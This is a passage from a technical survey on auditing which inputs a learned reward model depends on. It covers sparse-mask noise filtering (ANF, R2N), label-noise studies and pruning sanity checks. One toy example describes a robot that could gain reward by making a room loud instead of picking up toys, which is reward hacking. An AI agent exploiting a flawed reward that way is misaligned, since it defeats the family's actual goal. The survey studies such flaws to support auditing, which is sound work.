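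where scrambling means taking the input's value from another, randomly chosen example. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that the loss doubles. This is a measure of one fitted model on one distribution of data, and nobody needs to look inside the model to compute it.

They distinguish it from two measures that people often confuse with it. The first comes from refitting without the input and comparing the losses. This involves two different models, so it measures how much the training algorithm relies on the input. The second, which they call model class reliance, is the range of reliance across all models that predict nearly as well as a reference model, and it describes the prediction problem. Every good model in the class relies on the input if the bottom of the range is well above 1, and none does if the top is close to 1.

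The toy box shows how wide the range can be. Suppose people rate single clips, each rating is $x_1$ plus noise with variance 0.5, and the loss is squared error. The model that predicts $x_1$ has a loss of 0.5, which rises to 2.5 when the true count is scrambled, so its reliance on $x_1$ is 5. The camera model, $x_2/1.1$, has a loss of 0.59 and a reliance on $x_1$ of exactly 1. If a loss of 0.59 is good enough, good models' reliance on the true count ranges from 1 to at least 5. An auditor who sees one of these models therefore can't infer what the next training run will produce.

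The guarantee for the range requires bounded losses and, in its basic form, a reference model chosen in advance. With high probability, the true range extends only slightly beyond the range among models that do well on the sample. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting intervals are too wide for practical use, and treat the theorem as support for the point estimates. They also give methods for computing the range for linear and kernel models but leave neural networks as an open problem. They applied their approach mainly to COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts reoffending. Working only from its predictions, they concluded that race, sex and proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in its scores. This conclusion assumes that their own class of models contained a good one that relied on those inputs as much as COMPAS did.

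The ratio is easy to compute for a single reward model, but the result depends on how the auditor scrambles the input. Suppose the score includes a large weight on temperature that the comparisons never determined. If the auditor gives both clips in a pair the same new temperature, neither $\Delta$ nor the loss changes, so the reliance is exactly 1 however large the weight is. Drawing a new temperature for each clip separately does change the loss. It is also closer to what the agent will face, since the agent can compare rooms at different temperatures.

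## Experiments with planted noise features

An auditor of a real reward model rarely knows which inputs should matter, so it is hard to tell whether a mask has picked out the right ones. Experimenters can avoid this problem by adding inputs that they know are noise because they contain only random numbers. They can then check whether a sparse network keeps fewer connections to these inputs than to the real ones.

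Grooten, Sokar and colleagues ran this test on the networks that choose a simulated robot's actions (*Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). Muslimani and colleagues then applied the method to reward models. In both cases, training moved connections towards the real inputs, but the masks also kept many connections to noise. In several tasks, the robots did about as well with a random mask that never changed.

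### Noise filtering in policy networks

Grooten and colleagues used four simulated robots: a humanoid, a half-cheetah, a two-legged walker and a hopper. The simulator describes each robot's state with a list of numbers, 17 for the half-cheetah. The researchers added random numbers to this list, drawn afresh at every time step from a standard normal distribution, until noise made up between 80% and 99% of it. They did not tell the agent which inputs were real. At 99% noise, the half-cheetah has 1,700 inputs and the humanoid has 37,600.

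The agents learn with SAC or TD3, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both train an actor network, which chooses actions, and critic networks, which estimate how much reward will follow. The agents receive the true reward, so these experiments involve no preferences. Each network has two hidden layers of 256 units. Automatic Noise Filtering (ANF) makes only the input layer sparse, by removing a random 80% of its weights at the start. Every 1,000 time steps, ANF runs the SET cycle, which replaces the weakest 5% of the connections.

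With 90% noise, the humanoid trained with TD3 reached an average return (the total true reward in an episode) of 817 with dense networks and 4,968 with ANF. The ANF return is about what dense networks achieve without noise. The gap was smaller for the half-cheetah, which reached 9,453 with dense networks and 11,086 with ANF. Even with 99% noise, a half-cheetah trained with SAC and ANF averaged 10,007.

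Each input starts with about $256 \times 0.2 \approx 51$ connections. In the half-cheetah networks, training raised the average for real inputs and lowered it for noise inputs. The most convincing evidence that training moves connections to informative inputs comes from a variant in which Grooten and colleagues shuffled the order of the inputs every million steps without signalling the change to the agent. After a shuffle, many columns that had carried real measurements carried noise, and the average count for the real inputs fell close to its starting value. The average then rose again as the network moved connections to the columns that now carried the measurements, which a lucky starting mask can't explain.

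Despite the averages, some of the half-cheetah's 17 real inputs ended with fewer than 51 connections. Grooten and colleagues consider these inputs redundant, meaning that the agent can manage without them. That is plausible, but it means that a low count could indicate either noise or a real measurement that the other inputs duplicate.

Noise inputs also kept some of their connections. Removing all of them was impossible with the main settings Grooten and colleagues used, though they describe it as challenging. At 90% noise, the half-cheetah's actor network has 170 inputs, so its first layer has $170 \times 256 = 43{,}520$ possible connections and keeps 20% of them, or 8,704. The 17 real inputs can use at most $17 \times 256 = 4{,}352$ of these, so at least 4,352 must go to the 153 noise inputs, an average of about 28 each. Longer training can't reduce this minimum because ANF keeps the number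 of connections constant.

A mask with a fixed number of connections can exclude all the noise only if the share of connections it keeps is no larger than the real inputs' share of all inputs. In one experiment, Grooten and colleagues met this condition by setting the sparsity equal to the noise fraction:

| Noise fraction | Return with matching sparsity | Return with 80% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
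| 90% | 11,041 | 11,914 |
| 95% | 10,259 | 9,921 |
| 98% | 10,090 | 9,250 |
| 99% | 8,641 | 10,007 |

Neither setting was consistently better over five runs. The paper kept 80% as the default to avoid assuming that the agent knows the noise fraction. A developer who wants a readable mask also doesn't know how many inputs matter, and the right sparsity depends on that number. But these returns suggest that trying sparser input layers would do little harm to performance.

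Making the hidden layer sparse too was riskier. With 95% of all weights missing, the humanoid's return barely fell, to 4,806, but the half-cheetah's fell to 8,358, below the dense network's return.

Grooten and colleagues also tested whether the mask has to change. On the humanoid with 90% noise, a static random mask did significantly worse than ANF but still beat the dense network. They suggest that having fewer connections to the noisy inputs is enough to reduce the distraction. So a network can get part of the benefit from a mask that contains no information about which inputs matter.

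### Why random numbers are easy to filter out

In an appendix, Grooten and colleagues explain why training should weaken the connections to noise. Suppose that the true output is $a x_1$ and that the model computes $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, where $x_2$ is noise. With half the squared error as the loss, the average slope with respect to $w_2$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2}\right] = (w_1 - a)\,\mathbb{E}[x_1 x_2] + w_2\,\mathbb{E}[x_2^2].$$

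They assume that $w_1$ is already close to $a$, which leaves only the second term. That term always pushes $w_2$ towards zero, so magnitude pruning will remove it. The assumption isn't necessary for independent noise with a mean of zero, because $\mathbb{E}[x_1 x_2]$ is zero and the first term vanishes from the start.

The first term does not vanish if both inputs have nonzero means, or if $x_2$ is a proxy that correlates with $x_1$. Training can then give $x_2$ a substantial weight while $w_1$ is still wrong, and that weight may survive several rounds of pruning.

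An experiment on the half-cheetah shows how much the mean matters. With 98% noise and SAC, the returns were as follows:

| Mean of the noise | ANF | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,250 | 6,124 |
| 1 | 5,642 | 3,744 |
| −2 | 5,048 | 419 |
| 4 | 637 | −35 |

ANF did better every time, but at a mean of 4 neither agent learned much. Many real sensors have a far larger offset. For example, a thermometer in a room that stays within a degree or so of 20 gives readings about 20 standard deviations from zero. Developers can subtract the mean before training, and in a reward model with a linear score the offset cancels out of $\Delta$. A proxy's correlation with the real feature is harder to remove because it makes the proxy useful for prediction.

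Noise with a large standard deviation hurt performance less than offset noise. When Grooten and colleagues raised the standard deviation from 1 to 16, with 90% of the features being noise, SAC with ANF still did almost as well on half-cheetah as the dense agent had at a standard deviation of 1.

### R2N and the reward model

R2N ("Robust-to-Noise") randomly removes 80% of the weights in the reward model's input layer. After every 100 weight updates, it uses RigL to replace the weakest 20% of the remaining connections. Muslimani and colleagues chose these settings after searching update intervals from 20 to 1,000 and drop fractions from 5% to 20%. R2N also gives the actor and critic networks sparse input layers. The reward model is an ensemble of three networks with separate masks, so an input is cut off from the reward only if it has no path in any of the three.

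A simulated teacher compares two 50-step clips according to the true reward, so the labels contain no mistakes and the agent can be evaluated on the reward it should have learned. The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated robots. The table gives average final returns over 14 runs for PEBBLE with and without R2N. PEBBLE is a preference-based algorithm in which the agent explores on its own before any comparisons arrive.

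| Task | Noise fraction | Comparisons | PEBBLE (dense) | PEBBLE with R2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 90% | 400 | 660 | 717 |
| Walker-walk | 90% | 4,000 | 341 | 455 |
| Cheetah-run | 90% | 1,000 | 238 | 405 |
| Quadruped-walk | 70% | 4,000 | 185 | 309 |
| Humanoid-stand | 70% | 10,000 | 6 | 128 |

R2N also improved two other preference-based algorithms, SURF and RUNE, on every task, and all 15 differences were statistically significant. However, in a separate set of five runs on Cheetah-run, R2N recovered only a little over a quarter of the score lost to noise. The dense agent scored 765 without noise and 238 with 90% noise, while R2N scored 385 with the same noise. Without noise, R2N scored 710, slightly less than the dense agent.

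### What the returns show about the reward model

These returns come from the whole system, and most of the improvement seems to come from the policy networks. Muslimani and colleagues tested the parts separately on Cheetah-run with 90% noise:

| Networks with sparse input layers | Final return |
|---|---|
| None | 238 |
| Reward model only | 265 |
| Actor and critics only | 327 |
| All | 385 |

The standard errors for the top two rows are both over 20, so a sparse reward model on its own may have made no difference. Adding one to sparse actor and critic networks raised the return by 58 points, which was significant (p = 0.022). A sparse reward model therefore seems to help, at least when the actor and critic networks can handle the noise themselves.

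Adding comparisons had little effect on R2N's return on this task. The return was 373 with 100 comparisons and 416 with 10,000, and it was highest, at 499, with 200. Since more comparisons should produce a better reward model, something other than the number of labels was apparently limiting the agent's return, which makes the return a poor measure of the reward model's quality.

The comparison with a static mask is more important for auditing. Here a random mask, fixed from the start, replaces the changing one in the reward model and in the policy networks. The results are averages of five runs:

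| Task | R2N | Static random mask | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 730 | 738 | 0.62 |
| Walker-walk | 435 | 368 | 0.16 |
| Cheetah-run | 385 | 377 | 0.36 |
| Quadruped-walk | 356 | 284 | 0.21 |
| Humanoid-stand | 155 | 81 | 0.02 |

The difference in final return is significant only on Humanoid-stand. With five runs, a test can easily miss a real effect, and the risk varies by task. Given the published standard errors, R2N's lead on Quadruped-walk would have had to exceed about 150 points to be significant, so we can learn very little from that comparison. On Cheetah-run, the threshold was only about 34 points, and the static mask achieved 95% of R2N's improvement over the dense network, although R2N learned significantly faster. In the first version of their paper, from 2024, Muslimani and colleagues described the advantage over a static mask on Cheetah-run and Walker-walk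 as marginal.

An auditor reading the static mask would find about as many connections per noise input as per real input, so they would learn nothing about what the reward model uses. Yet the agent did almost as well, so high returns are poor evidence that a mask is informative. A network with a static mask can still learn to ignore noise by giving it small weights, or weights that cancel out in later layers, but neither is visible in the mask.

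### Counting the connections

The connection counts are better evidence. Muslimani and colleagues plotted them for Cheetah-run and Walker-walk, and in both tasks R2N's reward models ended with many more connections per real input than per noise input. The reward models stop training halfway through the run, so their masks stay fixed from then on and an auditor could inspect the final masks.

How clean can those masks be? Muslimani and colleagues don't give a figure, but their settings imply a minimum amount of noise, by the same arithmetic as for ANF. In Cheetah-run with 90% noise, the state has 171 numbers, of which 17 are real. The formula for the reward also takes the action, which adds six more real inputs. With 128 units in the first layer, this gives:

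1. The layer has room for $177 \times 128 = 22{,}656$ connections, and R2N keeps 20% of them, about 4,531.
2. The 23 real inputs can hold at most $23 \times 128 = 2{,}944$.
3. At least 1,587 connections must therefore go to the 154 noise inputs, or about 10 each.

So at least 35% of the connections in the mask come from noise inputs, however well training goes. If the code leaves actions out of the reward model's input, the minimum rises to about 14 connections per noise input.

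The real figure is probably much higher. *Dynamic Sparsity for Robust Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter paper by Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues, plots the reward model's connection counts on a scale marked from 50 to 100. That scale fits a 256-unit layer better than a 128-unit one, because each input would start with 51 connections rather than about 26. In the 256-unit layer, the minimum for noise is about 21 connections per input. If the real inputs in that layer averaged 100 connections, the noise inputs would still have about 44 each, and three quarters of all the connections in the mask would come from noise inputs.

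This result is disappointing for an auditor who wants to rule inputs out, because the no-path guarantee applies only to inputs with no connections, and a network with these settings has to connect many of the noise inputs. In Cheetah-run, R2N would need a sparsity of at least 87% to leave every noise input unconnected. In the two tasks with 70% noise, the real inputs can hold all the connections even at 80% sparsity, so the network could leave every noise input unconnected, but the published connection plots cover only tasks with 90% noise.

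An auditor could still rank the inputs by their number of connections and look for a gap between the real ones and the noise. The published averages make this look promising, but they don't show how much the two groups overlap, and the ANF results suggest that some real inputs would rank low.

The "real" inputs also include some that a reward model hardly needs. In Cheetah-run, the true reward depends only on how fast the cheetah runs forward. Its joint angles help the actor network decide how to move, but they add little to a reward model that already uses the speed. An average over all 17 real inputs could rise because the reward model connected to the speed, or because it connected to joint angles that merely accompany fast running. The second would be a mistake that an audit should catch, but it would look like a success in the plots.

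At any moment, a fifth of the connections are also at most 100 updates old, because R2N's published pseudocode keeps the drop fraction constant, whereas RigL normally reduces it over time. These connections start with zero weight, so they may have little effect on the score, but they add as much to a simple count as connections that survived all of training. An auditor with access to the training record could exclude the newest ones.

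### Whether the surviving connections matter

Neither Grooten and colleagues nor Muslimani and colleagues report removing or scrambling the surviving inputs and measuring how the network's output changes. Their ablations remove parts of the training method, such as the changing mask. The experiments therefore provide evidence about structural dependence and the agent's success, but they do not test functional dependence.

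The missing test is to redraw the noise inputs in a set of clips, keep everything else the same, and measure how much a trained reward model's predicted preferences change. Planted noise suits this test unusually well because it is independent of the real inputs, so redrawing it can't create an impossible situation. Changing one real input at a time could produce a cheetah whose joint positions and speed are incompatible. Muslimani and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could train the models and run the test.

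It would be worth running even if every noise input has only a tiny effect, because the effects add up over a clip. Suppose the score is linear and each of the 154 noise inputs has a slope of just 0.01. A comparison involves two clips of 50 steps, so the noise contributes to $\Delta$ a random amount with standard deviation

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{154 \times 50 \times 2} \approx 1.24.$$

A deviation of that size raises a prediction from 50% to 78%. An auditor who tested the inputs one at a time, at a single time step, would probably dismiss all of them.

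A result showing that R2N's reward models ignore planted noise would be reassuring about whether irrelevant inputs distract the models, but less so about whether an agent can exploit them. The noise values are random whatever the agent does, so a reward model that depends on them gives somewhat random rewards, but the agent can't learn to get more reward by changing the noise. Auditors worry most about dependence on inputs that the agent can influence, such as the loudness of a room, which a robot can change. These experiments didn't plant any inputs of that kind.

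### Noise that resembles real measurements

Muslimani and colleagues made the problem harder by making the noise resemble the real inputs. They trained an agent without noise, recorded how often each real input took each range of values, and drew the noise inputs from those records. On Cheetah-run with 90% noise and 4,000 comparisons, replacing standard normal noise with this imitation noise cut R2N's return from 434 to 220 and the dense agent's from 263 to 94. On Walker-walk, R2N lost its advantage and performed about as well as the dense agent with either 4,000 or 10,000 comparisons.

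These imitations are still much easier to detect than proxies. An imitation of the cheetah's speed takes plausible values, but each is drawn independently of how fast the cheetah is moving, so it can help predict the teacher's choices only by chance. Since a proxy can help predict those choices more reliably, there is little reason to expect a method that struggles with imitations to filter out proxies.

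The connection plots cover only the runs with standard normal noise, so it isn't known whether the masks still favoured the real inputs when R2N's advantage disappeared. If the real inputs vary more than standard normal noise, RigL may favour them partly because of their scale, just as it favours a distance in millimetres over the same distance in metres. Imitation noise has the same range of values as the real inputs, so a preference for the real inputs in runs with that noise would be much stronger evidence that the mask tracks relevance.

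### Labels with systematic mistakes

R2N's simulated teacher follows the true reward in every comparison, and Muslimani and colleagues have so far worked only with simulated teachers. People make mistakes, and some of their mistakes depend on what is in the clips. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe such mistakes with a function $N(\tau_1, \tau_2)$, the probability that the teacher gives the wrong label for a pair of clips. Earlier research mostly assumed that this probability is the same for every pair. They let it vary in several ways:

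- The teacher makes more mistakes when the two clips are similar.
- Mistakes depend on how much the clips differ in a chosen feature, such as the torque at the robot's joints, because large torques can make a movement look unstable.
- Mistakes fall on the pairs for which the reward model's own prediction is closest to 50%.
- A language model acts as the teacher and makes its own mistakes.

They also combined the third kind of mistake with one of the others. They tested these mistakes on simulated walking and running tasks and on robot-arm tasks, with 10% to 40% of the labels wrong. The main method they tested was RIME, which Cheng (2024) introduced to filter out mistaken labels while the reward model trains. RIME works well when mistakes are uniformly random. With feature-dependent mistakes, its performance sometimes fell sharply, and in most settings algorithms with no filter did better.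 Among the exceptions was the walker, where mistakes that depended on torque did less harm than uniform ones. Language models' mistakes resembled the feature-dependent kind.

A filter can recognise random mistakes because they don't fit the pattern in the other labels. But systematic mistakes form their own pattern, which a reward model can learn through the features that cause the mistakes.

The toy-room robot shows how this could affect a mask. Suppose the family always wants fewer toys on the floor, and that both clips in a pair are equally loud. They choose the wrong clip 10% of the time in quiet rooms and 30% of the time in loud rooms, where they are distracted. To match these rates, the reward model must score a tidier clip above a messier one by $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ in a quiet room but only by $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ in a loud one. It can't produce both gaps unless its scores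 depend on loudness. Good training will therefore preserve the connections from loudness, even though loudness doesn't affect what the family wants. If the family were wrong 20% of the time everywhere, the gap would be the same in every room and the model wouldn't need loudness as an input.

The extra dependence could also affect the robot's behaviour. One score that fits these choices subtracts 2.2 points per toy in a quiet room and 0.85 in a loud one (treating the toy counts as totals over a clip). With ten toys on the floor, the robot would gain 13.5 points by making the room loud, without picking anything up. Pruning wouldn't remove the loudness input, because that input improves the predictions, and an ablation test would correctly show that the score depends on it. The auditor could discover that the dependence comes from mistakes by asking the family to judge some of the loud clips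 again with the sound off.

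## Pruning and feature-selection studies

Most research on sparse networks concerns classifiers rather than reward models. Some studies rank inputs by their surviving connections and test whether the top-ranked inputs are useful. They often are, which is the best evidence for using a mask (the pattern of surviving connections) to infer what a network depends on. Other studies compare masks with random ones to test whether it matters which connections are kept. But an auditor wants to know what one particular network depends on, and almost all of these tests measure what is in the data or how accurate a network is.

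### QuickSelection

Atashgahi and colleagues based a feature-selection method called QuickSelection on neuron strength. It trains a sparsely connected denoising autoencoder with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. After each pass through the data, SET replaces the weakest 20% of the connections. A single training run ranks every input, and the user keeps as many of the top-ranked inputs as they need.

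Atashgahi and colleagues tested their feature ranking on Madelon, an artificial dataset with 500 features. Five carry information about the class, 15 are linear combinations of those five, and the other 480 are distractors. They removed the features one at a time, starting with the lowest-ranked, and trained a new classifier after each removal. Accuracy peaked after 480 removals, as it should if the ranking puts every distractor last. When they removed the highest-ranked features first, the classifier did no better than guessing after 20 removals.

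On MNIST, a classifier that saw only the top 50 pixels reached 93.5% accuracy when the sparse autoencoder ranked the pixels. With a dense autoencoder of the same shape, accuracy averaged 68.8% and varied widely between runs. Ranking inputs by the total size of their connections gave more accurate and more stable selections than ranking them by the number of connections. This matters for reading R2N's masks, because the published plots show counts.

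However, QuickSelection doesn't use the labels. It probably finds the features that predict the class because Madelon's 20 useful features are combinations of one another, so each helps the autoencoder rebuild the other 19, while a distractor helps rebuild only itself. If so, the method finds inputs that are related to each other, and in Madelon those happen to be the relevant ones. It might rank 20 noise inputs just as high if they were all copies of one another. In a simulated robot, joint angles that move together form a similar group of related inputs, whether or not anyone's preferences depend on them.

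### Strength and gradients on 18 datasets

A reward model does learn from labels, so the 2024 comparison by Atashgahi and colleagues is closer to the case at hand. They trained classifiers with two hidden layers on 18 datasets of images, text, gene activity, speech and sensor readings, plus Madelon. Each classifier was dense, trained with SET or trained with RigL, and they ranked its inputs either by neuron strength or by the average size of the output's gradient. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the top 100 inputs and measured its accuracy on new data. Three of the datasets show how much the results vary (accuracy in per cent):

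| Network | Ranking by | MNIST | Yale | Madelon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | strength | 96.0 | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| Dense | gradient | 96.2 | 63.9 | 81.5 |
| SET | strength | 96.0 | 74.6 | 78.4 |
| SET | gradient | 96.2 | 65.8 | 76.6 |
| RigL | strength | 96.1 | 71.5 | 79.8 |
| RigL | gradient | 96.2 | 73.9 | 75.8 |

On MNIST, the choice of method hardly matters because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so many different sets of 100 pixels will do. On Yale, a set of 165 photographs of faces, strength beats gradients by almost nine percentage points under SET but does worse under RigL. A fifth of the photographs are held out for testing, so nine points is about three photographs. On Madelon, strength wins with every kind of network, and the dense network gives the best ranking.

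With SET, gradients gave the better selection on 12 of the 18 datasets, including all the handwriting and text ones, and strength did better on the other six. Atashgahi and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on the data. But these results add up each measure over the whole of training. In an appendix that repeats the comparison using only the last training step, strength did better on 14 datasets and gradients on four. Many of the gaps are smaller than the variation between runs, so this doesn't prove that strength is the better measure of a finished network, but the overall preference for gradients can't be assumed to hold for audits.

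Sparse training helps a network cope with Madelon's distractor features, but it does not seem to make the first-layer weights a better guide to which features matter. In *Truly Sparse Neural Networks at Scale* (Curci, Mocanu and Pechenizkiy, 2021), a SET network that classified Madelon directly reached 71% accuracy, and 77% when weak hidden units were also removed, compared with 62% for a dense network. In the 18-dataset comparison, however, the dense network's weights were the better guide to which Madelon features matter. The two studies used different architectures, so the contrast is only suggestive.

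The word "sparse" also covers a wide range here. Atashgahi and colleagues chose the sparsity for each dataset by its validation loss, and the SET networks for MNIST and Yale had only 25% of their weights missing. A mask that dense can't be read by eye, so any information about the inputs has to come from the sizes of the weights.

Their comparison with other selection methods is more useful for ruling inputs out. LassoNet drops entire inputs during training, which leaves the empty columns required for the no-path guarantee. It gave the best selection on ten datasets, against seven for SET with gradients, though SET needed 88% less computation on average. STG, which multiplies each input by a learned gate, did worse. Its gates often shrank to small values without reaching zero, so every input kept a path to the output. For a small reward model with named variables, an auditor who wants to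 exclude inputs with certainty might do better to start with something like LassoNet than with R2N.

### What a new classifier can test

Nearly all of these experiments discard the network that produced the ranking, then score the ranking by training a new classifier on the selected inputs. A high score therefore shows that the selected inputs contain information about the label, but not that the original network used them.

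In the toy box example, suppose a reward model uses only the camera's estimate, but a ranking method wrongly puts the true toy count first. A new classifier trained on the true count would do extremely well, so the wrong ranking would get an excellent score. The correct ranking, which puts the camera's estimate first, would score slightly lower because the camera is noisy. The test therefore favors explanations that name good predictors. Jacovi and Goldberg warned of a similar problem with human judges, who favor explanations that name sensible features.

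This is not a problem for feature selection, where the goal is to decide which measurements to keep collecting. Atashgahi and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't need a new classifier. They generated data with 100 informative features and 100 noise features, then counted how many informative features ranked in the top 100. Random guessing would find half of them on average. The sparse networks found more as the data grew from 100 to 10,000 samples, and with 1,000 samples or more, ranking features by strength found more than ranking them by gradients. This is a clean test of relevance, but it doesn't show how the network's output would change if someone changed an input.

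### Shuffled masks

Around 2020, several groups working on image classifiers began testing whether the masks produced by popular pruning methods contained any information. They took a finished mask, kept the number of connections in each layer but randomized their positions within it, and trained the resulting network. If accuracy didn't fall, the exact positions didn't matter.

In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested three methods. SNIP and GraSP use gradients to choose a mask before training. The lottery-ticket method trains a dense network, prunes its smallest weights, resets the remaining weights to their starting values and trains again. None of the three methods did worse when the masks were shuffled within each layer, or when the masks were chosen using images with scrambled pixels and random labels.

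They then drew masks at random instead of using a pruning method, fixing only the share of weights to keep in each layer. With 90% of the weights removed from a 32-layer network, these "random tickets" reached 93.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images, compared with 92.6% to 92.8% for the three pruning methods. The share kept in layer $l$ of $L$ was proportional to $(L-l+1)^2 + (L-l+1)$, so earlier layers kept a larger share of their weights.

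Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, independently reached the same conclusion and extended it to ImageNet. They shuffled masks from SNIP, GraSP, magnitude pruning and a fourth method, SynFlow, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. GraSP did as well when they kept the weights it rated least important. SynFlow scores each weight by summing the products of absolute weights along every path through that weight, the same kind of sum that limits how much an input can affect a score. It does this before training and without data, so the connections it scores highest can't reflect the task.

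In *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, Singh and Liu (2021) suggest that this immunity arises partly because shuffling hardly changes the distribution of the surviving weights' values.

The results are quite different for masks that come from trained weights. When Frankle and colleagues pruned a network after training, shuffling the mask lowered its accuracy, and the later in training they pruned, the more the positions of the surviving connections mattered. Su and colleagues also found that methods which keep the trained weights pass their checks. This evidence is less direct because one check shuffled the weights among the surviving connections without moving the connections, and the other pruned using half the data, so neither isolates the effect of the mask.

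More recent methods can find informative masks earlier. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) ran the same controls on a 20-layer network, and its masks consistently beat their shuffled versions, especially at high sparsity. The 2020 results therefore seem to apply to particular methods that prune before training, rather than to masks in general. A mask from R2N is more promising because it develops during training.

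### What the shuffling controls mean for inputs

These experiments shuffle every layer at once, so they don't isolate the input layer. Even if they did, the result would be hard to transfer, because the networks are convolutional, which means they slide the same small filters across the whole image. Removing a first-layer weight removes one colour at one position within one filter, everywhere in the image, but doesn't disconnect any pixel from the network. Text reward models have the same problem. Pruning also tends to thin out the input layer least, though it is the layer an auditor would most like to read. In the 2025 experiments, all the methods kept the largest shares of weights in the first and last layers.

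Accuracy controls such as shuffling test whether the surviving positions help with the task, not whether the network uses them. The no-path guarantee, that an input with no path to the output can't affect it, holds even for a random mask. But if the mask is random, a connection's survival is not evidence that its input matters for the task.

For a reward model with named variables, a sharper control would be easy to run. It would permute the columns of the final R2N input mask, so that each input receives the connections that training gave to another input, and then retrain with the mask held fixed. Unlike the static masks that Muslimani and colleagues tried, a permuted mask would keep the uneven number of connections per input but assign them to the wrong inputs. If the retrained model predicted preferences just as well, connection counts would be weak evidence of which inputs the reward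 model depends on.

### Different masks with equal accuracy

If training discovered which connections a task needs, separate runs should find similar masks. Liu, Van der Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Topological Insights into Sparse Neural Networks*, measured how similar they are. Hidden units have no fixed order, so the first step is to pair up the units of two networks. For units whose sets of incoming connections are $A$ and $B$, the distance is

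$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. An algorithm finds the pairing with the smallest total distance, averages over the layer, and moves on to the next.

Liu and colleagues trained ten SET networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Each began with a mask that differed from the previous network's in only 1% of its connections. During training the masks drifted apart, to a distance of about 0.6, but all ten networks reached between 87.3% and 88.0% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ten networks started from unrelated masks. Their masks stayed far apart, and their final accuracies were within one percentage point of each other.

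Unlike the shuffling experiments, these use fully connected networks, in which each pixel has its own column of weights. The CIFAR-10 measurements are also of the first layer, so they are direct evidence about input connections. An auditor would be wrong to treat the exact wiring of one network as a fact about the task, because another run would produce different wiring that works equally well.

But this distance is a poor measure of whether the runs depend on the same inputs. Two networks could both use the same 100 pixels and ignore the rest, with each hidden unit connected to ten of the 100 at random. A unit from one network and a unit from the other would then share one pixel on average, out of 19 between them, so their distance would be about 0.95. Pairing up the most similar units would lower the distance, but it would stay far from zero.

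The masks did improve as they changed. Liu and colleagues saved the masks of very sparse networks at intervals during training, gave them new random weights and trained them again. Later masks reached higher accuracy than earlier ones, so SET had put useful information into the positions of the connections. Eventually, though, networks with new weights became less accurate than those that kept the weights SET had learned.

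How much the mask matters also depends on the sparsity. When more than about 20% of the connections were kept, static random masks matched the dense network on both datasets. When only 5% were kept, SET networks beat the dense network on CIFAR-10, but static networks did worse than it. R2N keeps 20% of its input connections, which is at the edge of the range where random masks did as well as the dense network, so it isn't very surprising that its static-mask control came close on several tasks.

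The random order of the training data can also change which weights pruning removes. *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning* (2021) reports training a network several times from identical starting weights, changing only the order of the examples. Magnitude pruning removed different weights each time. The published plots cover middle layers, so they don't show how many input connections changed.

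An auditor would want to know how much the most strongly connected inputs overlap between runs. R2N makes this easy to measure, because its reward model already contains three separately masked networks. In Cheetah-run with 90% noise, an auditor could list the 23 most connected of the 177 inputs in each network (there are 23 real inputs, counting the actions) and compare the lists. Two unrelated lists would share about three inputs ($23^2/177$). If the real lists shared 20, the ranking would at least be reproducible, although a proxy can be selected reproducibly too, as with stability selection. If they shared only six, an auditor should not draw conclusions from any one of them.

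### Good subnetworks inside random weights

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, took the idea of learning a mask to its extreme. They never trained the weights at all. Their algorithm, edge-popup, works as follows:

1. Give every weight a random value and never change it.
2. Give every connection a separate score.
3. Run the network using only the connections with the highest scores in each layer, for example the top 30%.
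4. Use gradients to raise the scores of connections that would reduce the loss, including absent ones, and go back to step 3.

On ImageNet, a subnetwork of 20.6 million random weights reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as an ordinary trained network with 21.8 million weights. The random weights in each layer all had the same size and differed only in sign.

This is the strongest demonstration that a mask can contain information, since everything the network learned is in the mask. It also shows why that information may be unreadable. A connection survives because its random weight happens to combine well with other random weights in later layers, so different random weights would leave a different set of connections for the same task. Neuron strength doesn't help either, because when every weight in a layer has the same size, an input's strength is just its number of connections times a constant.

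Ramanujan and colleagues selected connections in every layer of convolutional networks, so their results are not specific to input columns. But they show that a sparse network can perform well with connections that work only with a particular set of random weights, so good performance doesn't establish that the connections reflect the structure of the problem.

### Features inside pruned language models

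The features of interest in a text reward model are inside the network, so it matters how pruning affects them. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, studied this in three language models with one to two billion parameters (Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B). They removed up to 60% of the weights without retraining, then trained sparse autoencoders on the internal states of the original and pruned models. A sparse autoencoder is an added network that represents an internal state as a few active features from a large dictionary, here 64 out of at least 9,216. A feature counted as surviving if it and a feature in the pruned model's dictionary were each other's closest match and pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

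One study compared plain magnitude pruning with a method called Wanda, which scores a weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of the input it receives. That product doesn't change when a sensor switches from metres to millimetres, so Wanda avoids magnitude pruning's problem with units. When 30% of Gemma 2's weights were removed, 79% of the features survived under Wanda and 21% under magnitude pruning. Wanda's own weakness is that it gives a weight a score of zero, however large the weight is, if its input is always zero in the calibration data, like the child flag.

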